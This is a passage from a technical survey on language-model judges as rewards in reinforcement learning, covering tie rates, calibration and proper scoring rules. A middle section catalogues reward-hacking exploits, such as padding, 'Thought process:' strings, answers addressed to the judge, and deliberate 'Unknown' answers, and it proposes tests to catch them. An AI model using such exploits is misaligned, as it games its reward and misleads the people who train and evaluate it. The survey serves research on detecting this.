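Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, studied this more directly on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each response against a list of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10, and the weighted total became the reward for GRPO. Ratings produced the better policy in ten of 16 comparisons, which covered two policies, two judges and four tests. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they did so in seven of eight, even though ratings made that judge agree less often with the majority verdict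 of three larger models, the study's measure of accuracy, in all four settings.

Tied scores are a likely reason. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses and the judge gives six of them 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied, a tie rate of 53.6%. The top six responses all get the same advantage, so the policy can't learn which of them is best. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. In seven of the eight, they also reduced the share of groups in which every response had the same score.

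The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Ratings were also more consistent when the judge repeated its assessment, which could have helped training. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. On HealthBench, a medical test, one policy scored 0.158 with true-or-false verdicts (standard deviation 0.014) and 0.164 with ratings.

Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it or not at all. Writing the critique afterwards gave the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage was strongest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and they suggest that a mistaken critique can mislead such a judge into a wrong verdict. That would explain why a critique afterwards beats one beforehand. But a critique written after the verdict can't change it, so its advantage over no critique must come from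 the different instructions or from chance.

A low tie rate isn't enough to make a reward useful, since adding random noise to the scores would remove every tie without helping the policy learn. A better check is to take responses that tie under true-or-false verdicts and measure how often the ratings order them the same way a stronger judge does.

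## Testing whether the reward can be exploited

A judge that is accurate on existing completions can still give a poor reward, because a policy in training writes new completions and repeats whatever scores well. A designer should therefore look for ways to raise the reward without improving the answer, before the policy finds them.

### Five ways to raise a contrastive reward

Leakage becomes an exploit when a phrase in the completion makes the judge rely on the leaked clue. Suppose a program creates distractors for the coat question by changing the right answer by a few cents, so the candidates are $100, $99.63 and $100.41. The completion "This shop uses round prices" would identify $100 without any reasoning about discounts. LineupRL's early trial with edited series also had leakage, since the judge was right 72.5% of the time without a caption.

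Weak wrong options let the policy find the answer by elimination. If a multiple-choice version offers $100, $75 and $60, the policy can choose $100 just by working out that the old price was above $80. In a target contrast, the policy isn't shown the candidates, but if it writes "It cost more than $80", the judge can still rule out $75 and $60.

A completion can also argue against the distractor instead of supporting the reference, as completion C did earlier. A shorter version is "It isn't $96, because the 20% applies to the old price", which is true but gives no answer.

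Sometimes one detail is enough to separate the correct answer from the wrong alternatives. If the alternatives are $96 and $64, the answer "The old price has three digits" could earn nearly as much as a full solution. Similarly, a chart caption that gives only the final value can identify its series while leaving out everything else a reader would want to know.

The last exploit is for the model to address the judge in its answer. Self-praise doesn't help in a target contrast, but an instruction might. For example, "Choose the answer a textbook would give" steers the judge towards round, typical numbers on any question. When the judge compares two completions, self-praise can help, so a solution that ends "I have checked this twice" may beat the same solution without that line.

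### Which exploit a policy finds first

A flaw in a judge affects training only if the policy writes text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first exploit from each pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewards it would earn per training step at the start:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

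With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of responses has an exposure of 1.2.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges, each of which compared a single answer with the reference. The exploit patterns included a lone bracket and the words "Thought process:". An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, since in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more often spread later.

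The original model wrote such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that contained them. In control runs where the data lacked these patterns, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where GRPO gives each rare reward more weight. Strong distractors may make honest success rarer, which would give more weight to any exploit that still works.

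The judges in these experiments did not compare answers with wrong alternatives, but a designer could adapt the method to contrastive rewards. The designer would sample answers from the starting policy, count how often each of the five exploits appears, and multiply that frequency by how far the exploit's average reward exceeds the group's average.

### Whether comparison makes a judge harder to mislead

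*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends pairwise judging when comparing two responses is easier than grading one. However, comparison can give irrelevant differences between the responses more influence on the judgment.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one a judge preferred. They then told a model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable, without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. (They call these stylistic features "distractors", which here does not mean wrong answers.) Averaged over four judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rewriting flipped about 35% of preferences when the judges compared the two answers directly, but only about 9% when they graded each answer separately from 1 to 7.

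A second experiment helps show whether grades seem robust only because they miss small differences. Judges assessed whether answers followed formatting instructions. When grading two equally good answers in different styles, judges gave both the same grade in 85% to 93% of cases, whereas pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the instructions allowed ties. The grades still responded to quality. When the worse answer broke an instruction and sounded more assertive, grading identified the better one about as accurately as before, while pairwise accuracy fell sharply. Tripathi and colleagues didn't test judges that reason before giving a verdict.

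Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar weakness in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it assessed a single solution. They suggest that comparison trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, which depended on more than correctness.

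A judge that scores one solution at a time can also be exploited. In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the reward from such a judge kept rising after the policy's accuracy had peaked at 72.6% and begun to fall. Late in training, the judge accepted a solution to a problem about counting the orders in which a secretary could type a pile of letters, even though the policy had wrongly treated the ninth letter as always coming first. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to write "Thought Process:" in place of a solution in 94% of its outputs, because the judge marked this as correct.

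An opposing argument helped more than a second solution. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution, peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when training rewarded solutions that matched known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. The critic needed a word limit because without one it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

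In these pairwise experiments, the two responses can differ in tone. In a target contrast, the judge matches one completion against several candidates, so the completion's tone is the same in every comparison. The results therefore raise more concern about RARO's critic, which compares two answers, than about LineupRL's judge.

### Training against a flawed check

Researchers can measure how much a flawed reward harms a policy only if they know the true quality of each output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute it. A model names the features of a request that led a set of access rules to allow or block it. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, few enough for the program to find every minimal set of features that guarantees the decision. The exact score penalises explanations that omit relevant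 features or include irrelevant ones.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the exact score and with flawed versions of it as rewards, and recorded the exact score of every output. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table covers two runs, it gives their mean.

| Reward used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.871 |
| Language model picks out the named features | 0.865 |
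| Exact score under outdated rules | 0.858 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.663 |
| Whether the named features are enough to guarantee the decision | 0.653 |

The last reward taught the model to pad its explanations. In one run, the model scored 0.940 on new requests under that reward, while its exact score fell to 0.667. One explanation named eight features when three would have been enough. Rewarding the right decision failed because nearly every output received full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal.

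A reward based on a judge's pick in a target contrast has the same weakness as the reward that led to padding, because extra claims that fit all the candidates equally don't lower the score. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for irrelevant content.

They also measured each flawed reward before training by its *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counting as half. For the coat question, the right order of the earlier completions, from best to worst, is A, B, C. The margin ranks C above both A and B, so it gets two of the three pairs wrong and has a selection error of 0.67. A judge that picks $100 after all three completions ties on every pair, so its selection error is 0.50. Adding the reference's log-probability to half the margin gives a selection error of 0. A real test would use many questions and include padded completions.

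Selection error helped predict which rewards would do harm. At the same selection error, rewards that overrated outputs did more damage than those that underrated them. The reward that led to padding did some damage in all ten replication runs, and the damage was clear in seven. The loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. The study covers one kind of task and no model above 4 billion parameters, and none of its rewards used a distractor.

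Some reward flaws do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares training on a standard set of about three programming tests per task with training on a stricter set of about 105. The standard tests accepted many programs that the stricter ones rejected, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But after 400 steps, the policy trained on the standard tests was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and training didn't make them more common. Sampling 16 programs per task before training was enough to predict where most of the undeserved reward would go.

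### Why training records can't reveal accepted errors

A harmless flaw and a serious one can produce the same training reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a fixed check that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. The training record contains the prompts, responses, verdicts, probabilities and gradients. None of these depends on whether an accepted response is correct, so the record would be the same if every accepted response were correct. A monitor that uses only the record will therefore raise the alarm equally often whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. No method that relies only on the record can guarantee that it will reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses.

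In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After GRPO, 99.4% of responses passed the check, but only 2.2% were correct. If the task had required only the last two digits, every response that passed would have been correct, and the training record would have been identical.

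Moya and colleagues then labelled accepted responses as correct or wrong and used the labels to adjust the training. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they labelled every accepted response and 95.2% when they labelled a random quarter.

The proof assumes that the check is the only source of information about correctness. A person who reads the responses and recognises a mistake adds new information. The proof covers only right-or-wrong rewards, but the argument about the record should apply to contrastive ones too. Margins and candidate shares come from the scoring model, so plotting them in more detail doesn't show whether a caption's claims are true.

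### A test procedure

The following tests cover all five exploits. Nobody has tested them as a set, so the thresholds are only starting points.

| Test | The reward passes if | A failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Give the judge an empty completion | It picks the reference no more often than chance | Leakage |
| Give it another item's completion | The result is the same as with an empty one | Text that steers the judge on any item |
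| Use fresh distractors | The trained policy keeps at least three quarters of its gain over the starting policy | Elimination, attacks on familiar distractors, or reliance on one detail |
| Use a different judge | The policy keeps at least three quarters of its gain | Flaws specific to the training judge |
| Track correctness separately | It doesn't fall at two checks in a row while the reward rises | Any exploit that has taken hold |
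| Read 60 high-reward outputs | None earned its reward through an exploit | Exploits that the other tests missed |

The first two tests should be run before training and again whenever the distractors change. With 400 items and four candidates each, a judge that guesses should be right between about 21% and 29% of the time. If the reward uses answer probabilities, an empty completion may already have a nonzero margin, so the test should instead check that another item's completion doesn't raise the average margin. For multiple-choice questions, hiding the question tests whether the policy can find the right option without it.

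Zhang and colleagues used similar controls in their forecasting tests. On electricity demand, the error was 0.913 with empty captions, 0.912 with captions from other series and 0.204 with LineupRL's captions. The captions therefore helped because of the information they contained about each series.

New distractors should come from a different method, since more of the same kind may have the same weakness. Adding $400 as a candidate for the coat question would expose both "The old price has three digits" and the warning about $96, because neither rules out $400. The test should compare the trained policy's gain over the starting policy on the old and new distractors, because a lower raw score may only mean that the new ones are harder.

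The different judge should be a model from another family that played no part in training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise keeps its evaluation judge out of training. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because judges share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. They also describe a policy that was trained against one judge but learned to fool the different judge used to evaluate it.

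The separate measure of correctness must not be part of the reward. Exact matching works for questions with short answers, and a small labelled set is enough if labels are expensive. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 outputs every ten steps. They counted an exploit as established when its share of wrong but accepted outputs was at least five percentage points above the starting level at two checks in a row. A designer could also use this rule to decide when to stop training.

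If 5% of high-reward outputs were exploits, a random sample of 60 would have only a 4.6% chance of containing none. The people checking the sample by hand shouldn't know which judge or policy produced each result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people each labeled 120 examples to check the judges. Hand-checking can also reveal errors in the separate measure of correctness. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a review of 2,821 programs that passed the standard tests but failed the stricter ones confirmed that only about half were wrong.

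## Reading a margin as a confidence

A margin is not a probability, even when no policy has exploited it. An answer with a large margin can still be unlikely to be right, because the margin doesn't account for how common wrong answers are and depends on which wrong answers the designer chose as distractors.

### How common wrong answers are

Suppose a judge gives an answer a margin of 2, and the margin correctly measures the evidence in log-odds. Such evidence is e², or about 7.4, times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. For example, it might appear with 74% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Among 100 right and 100 wrong answers, 74 right and 10 wrong ones would have it, so an answer with this margin has a 74/84, or 0.88, probability of being right. If only one answer in ten is right, there are 900 wrong answers for every 100 right ones, and 90 of the wrong ones have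 the same evidence, so the probability falls to 74/164, or 0.45.

In general, the log-odds that an answer is right are the margin plus ln(share of right answers / share of wrong answers). If one answer in ten is right, the second term is −2.20, so an answer with a margin of 2 is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

This affects any judge trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, such as one trained on near-miss pairs. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) gives the general result for a model that learns to separate real data from artificial samples. The model's ideal output depends on the ratio of an item's probability as real data to its probability as an artificial sample, divided by the number of artificial samples per real one. If nine in ten answers are wrong where the judge is used, its log-odds should therefore be ln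 9 lower, the same 2.20.

### Different distractors, different scales

A margin based on answer probabilities already reflects how likely each answer was under the scoring model given the question alone, but only for the answers in the comparison. Suppose that after the specific completion for the coat question, the scoring model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to $100, 0.20 to $90, 0.05 to $96 and 0.01 to $64.

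| Distractor | Margin | Candidate share |
|---|---|---|
| $64 | 4.09 | 0.98 |
| $96 | 2.48 | 0.92 |
| $90 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| All three | 2.56 | 0.70 |

The probability of $100 is 0.60 in every row. The candidate share is the probability of $100 assuming one of the candidates is right, so it is too high whenever the candidates leave out a plausible answer.

Margins from different prompts are therefore not comparable. On another question, the scoring model might give the reference a probability of 0.20 and a weak distractor 0.002. The margin would be 4.61, larger than any in the table, although the answer is only a third as probable. This does no harm within a GRPO group, because every completion is scored with the same distractors, but it matters if a designer keeps every completion with a margin above 2 as training data.

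Reward models that learn from preference pairs have a similar limitation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine that constant, and a score of 3 on one prompt may mean less than a score of 1 on another.

Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, show when comparing labels can recover their true probabilities. Their scoring model learns to pick the true label out of a set that also contains randomly drawn labels. Before each comparison, they subtract from every label's score the logarithm of the probability of drawing that label. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, this recovers the correct probabilities even with one random label per example. Without the correction, the model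 underestimates the probability of labels that are often drawn as distractors. The proof requires every label to have some chance of being drawn, so it does not cover training against a few hand-picked wrong answers.

A more practical way to get a probability is to label a few hundred completions as right or wrong and fit an S-shaped curve that maps each margin to the probability that the answer is right. The curve applies only to data whose distractors were made the same way and whose share of right answers is similar.

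### Which rewards favour honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* compares a stated probability with what happens, and gives the best expected score to someone who states the true probability. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, stating 0.9 gives 0.33, and stating 1 gives 0.40.

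To test the contrastive rewards in the same way, suppose a policy answers questions on which $100 is right 60% of the time and $96 is right the other 40%, and it can't distinguish the two cases. The right answer is the reference and the other is the distractor. The table shows the expected reward for three probabilities the policy could assign to $100.

| Reward | 0.60 (honest) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
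| Margin | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Candidate share | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Logarithm of the candidate share | −0.67 | −0.98 | −1.85 |
| 1 if the likelier candidate is right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the logarithm of the candidate share is highest at the honest probability. The margin keeps growing as the policy becomes more extreme. The plain share also rewards certainty, although it flattens out near 1. Rewarding the likelier candidate gives the policy no reason to prefer any particular level of confidence, as long as $100 remains the likelier one.

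Even the logarithm of the share encourages honesty only about the candidates' relative probabilities. If $100 has a probability of 0.6, $96 has 0.3 and other answers have 0.1, the best share for $100 against $96 is 0.67. The choice of distractors can also distort the share. Suppose $96 is the distractor in only half of the cases where $100 is right, while $100 is always the distractor when $96 is right. The pair then appears equally often with either answer as the reference (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 × 1), so the best share is 0.5, although $100 is twice as likely to be right.

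A reward for a single pick becomes proper if it subtracts the probability that the policy gave that pick. A pick with a probability of 0.6 then earns 0.4 if it is right and −0.6 if it is wrong. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model that chooses among listed options, shows that training on this reward follows the gradient of the Brier score on average. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In three runs, the model's ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with this reward, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 after ordinary supervised training, and accuracy differed by less than a point. When the right answer is known, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends applying the scoring rule directly to all the option probabilities, which avoids the randomness of sampling a pick.

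GRPO can leave a model poorly calibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the log-probability the model gave to the actual result. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 when they removed the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, while accuracy hardly differed.

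Suppose, for example, that an event happens 80% of the time, and in a group of two completions, one predicts 0.80 and the other 0.95. The 0.95 prediction scores 0.17 higher when the event happens and 1.39 lower when it doesn't, so the 0.80 prediction scores better on average. But dividing by the standard deviation turns both differences into advantages of +1 and −1. The 0.95 prediction then gets +1 four times out of five and −1 the fifth time, so training favours it.

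### Rewarding a stated confidence

A designer can also ask the policy for its confidence and score that number directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RLCR, which needs no distractors. The policy writes an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the policy maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

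Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the relevant passages. The ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with a right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was 62.1% and 63.0%, respectively. On six other datasets, the ECE averaged 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the right-or-wrong reward, so the improvement carried over only in part.

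If the Brier score counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The policy can then do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, even without the double weight, the same strategy beats an honest answer whenever p is below about 0.65.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that policies do learn this trick. On the hardest questions in a similar version of HotpotQA, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 21.0% with a right-or-wrong reward and 20.3% with RLCR's reward. It scored 9.6% when the Brier score counted double and 2.0% with the logarithmic score. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both of the flawed rewards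 brought accuracy down to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but lowered it only slightly on another.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. When only one answer can be right, the confidences can sum to at most 1, so the policy has to divide its confidence among competing answers that it generates itself. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right, sets of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, the first diagnosis was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%.

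### DINCO: rating the rivals separately

In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) have the model rate each answer in a separate prompt, because a model that writes all its confidences together can make them add up to 1 by simple arithmetic. Their method, DINCO, needs no training. It relies on a model's tendency to accept a claim it knows little about just because the claim is in the prompt. For example, a model might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. The excess over 100% shows how far to discount both.

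Suppose a model answers the coat question with $100 and rates that answer at 0.8. In separate prompts, it rates its own distractors, $96 and $64, at 0.7 and 0.5. The total is 2.0, so DINCO's normalised confidence in $100 is 0.8/2.0, or 0.40. The full formula is

normalised confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × u(c) × k(c))

Here f is the model's rating, c₀ is its answer and the sum runs over the distractors c. The weights u and k come from a small language model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another.

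The uniqueness weight u prevents double counting. If the distractors also include "96 dollars", rated at 0.7, the total rises to 2.7 and the confidence falls to 0.30, even though the new distractor only repeats an existing one. DINCO gives each of the two equivalent distractors a weight of one half, which restores 0.40. The contradiction weight k is close to zero for a distractor that agrees with the answer, such as "one hundred dollars", so a mislabelled distractor barely lowers the confidence.

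DINCO divides by at least 1, which keeps weak distractors from raising the confidence. If the model rates its answer at 0.3 and two distractors at 0.1 each, the total is 0.5. Dividing by that total would raise the confidence to 0.6, but DINCO divides by 1 and leaves it at 0.3, since all three ratings are low.

Finally, DINCO averages this number with *self-consistency*, the fraction of repeated samples that give the same answer. If three of five samples give $100, the result is (0.40 + 0.60)/2, or 0.50. Wang and Stengel-Eskin combine the two because the answer a model is most likely to write often differs from the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, these answers matched on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

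DINCO was tested on TriviaQA with four small open models, on the harder SimpleQA with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on individual claims in biographies that two small models wrote. The table shows the average ECE across the models in each test.

| Method | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer alone | 0.279 | 0.478 | 0.480 |
| Several answers rated in one prompt | 0.320 | 0.437 | – |
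| Probability of generating the answer | 0.187 | 0.181 | – |
| Self-consistency | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Self-consistency weighted by ratings | 0.309 | 0.205 | – |
| Normalised ratings alone | 0.160 | 0.135 | 0.157 |
| DINCO | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.124 |

DINCO wasn't best for every model. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.177, compared with 0.084 for normalised ratings alone. With Qwen3-8B, though, DINCO with five samples and five distractors did better than self-consistency with 100 samples. Removing the weights raised the ECE of that model's normalised ratings from 0.171 to 0.358.

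A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only GPT-4.1's text output, without token probabilities, DINCO had an ECE of 0.161 but an AUC of 0.605. Self-consistency had a worse ECE, 0.220, but a much better AUC, 0.750. DINCO also depends on finding the serious rivals. If the model never generates the right answer as an alternative, nothing lowers its confidence in the wrong one.

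### CaliDist: trying to change the model's mind

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) puts the distractor into the prompt and measures how much it influences the model. After the model chooses an option, a new prompt might add "Wikipedia claims the answer is $96". Other versions ask whether the answer could be $96, or insert a misleading statement into the question.

Suppose the model chooses $100 with a confidence of 0.9. A distracting prompt that promotes $96 makes it switch, with a confidence of 0.6 in its new answer, while one that promotes $64 leaves it at $100 with a confidence of 0.8. *Prediction instability*, μ, is the sum of the confidences of the switched answers divided by the number of distracting prompts, which is 0.6/2, or 0.30. *Confidence instability*, δ, is the gap between the original confidence and the average under distraction, which is 0.9 − 0.7, or 0.20. The reliability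 score is (1 − μ)/δ, or 3.5. CaliDist rescales this score, passes it through an S-shaped curve fitted to 200 labelled examples, and multiplies the original confidence by the result. The multiplier is always below 1, so the method can correct only overconfidence.

The formula can give an enormous reliability score to a model that switches its answer for every distractor. If the model's confidence stays at 0.9 each time, δ is zero, and the code adds only a tiny constant to the denominator. Exact ties like this are most likely when models state their confidence in round numbers.

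CaliDist lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE over seven tests from 15.2% to between 4.1% and 4.5%, depending on the type of distractor, and Qwen3-8B's from 26.3% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. GPT-4o mini's average fell from 20.6% to between 2.8% and 4.1% with token probabilities, but barely changed with stated confidences, from 11.9% to between 10.9% and 12.2%.

The labelled examples probably account for much of the improvement. On a paraphrase test, a standard method without distractors lowered Llama's ECE from 13.5% to 3.7% by fitting its probabilities to the same number of labelled examples. CaliDist reached 2.5% in that comparison but 7.0% in the main results. The AUC is better evidence that the distractors help. It rose by 4 to 10 points for Qwen3-8B on four tests, and fitting a rising curve to the original confidences couldn't have achieved that, because it would leave their order unchanged.

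### Judges that can reject both answers

A judge that only picks the better of two solutions can't indicate that both are wrong. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, train an 8-billion-parameter judge to read two solutions together and rate each from 0 to 10. They convert a rating v into a probability of 0.1 + 0.08v that the solution is right. The reward is a sum over both solutions of the logarithm of that probability if the solution is right, or the logarithm of one minus that probability if it is wrong. This sum is *cross-entropy* with its sign reversed.

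Since the logarithm is a proper score, the judge does best when the converted probability matches the chance that the solution is right. A rating of 8 therefore means a probability of 0.74, not 0.80, and a 10 means 0.9 or higher. Before training, the judge gave nearly every solution a 10, and about half of those solutions were right. After training, its ratings were more spread out and followed accuracy much more closely, and it got better at recognising when both solutions were wrong. This makes it possible to sample more solutions only when neither of the first two looks right. With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 77% accuracy on the 2025 AIME using three quarters of the tokens that self-consistency used.

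Long reports have no single right answer to set the scale for scoring. In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) train agents that search the web and write reports. They first had a judge mark each criterion as unmet, partly met or met, without comparing the report to any other. About half of the reports scored close to 1, so the reward barely distinguished good reports from poor ones. The researchers then had the judge decide whether each report won, tied or lost against one from a stronger model. The agent lost nearly every time, so almost all the scores were zero.

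The version Xie and colleagues kept shows the judge both the agent's report and the reference report, and has it rate each from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The score is the agent's weighted total divided by the sum of the two totals. If the agent's total is 0.76 and the reference's is 0.80, the score is 0.49. The training code turns this into a reward of 0.75. It gives full reward for scores of 0.5 or more and none for scores below 0.425. Xie and colleagues suspect the first judge was generous because it had nothing to compare the reports with, but the final version also uses a finer scale, and they don't test the two changes separately.

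A score of 0.49 means that the judge rated the two reports about equally, not that the agent's report has a 49% chance of being the better one. A stronger reference report would lower the score even if the agent's work stayed the same.
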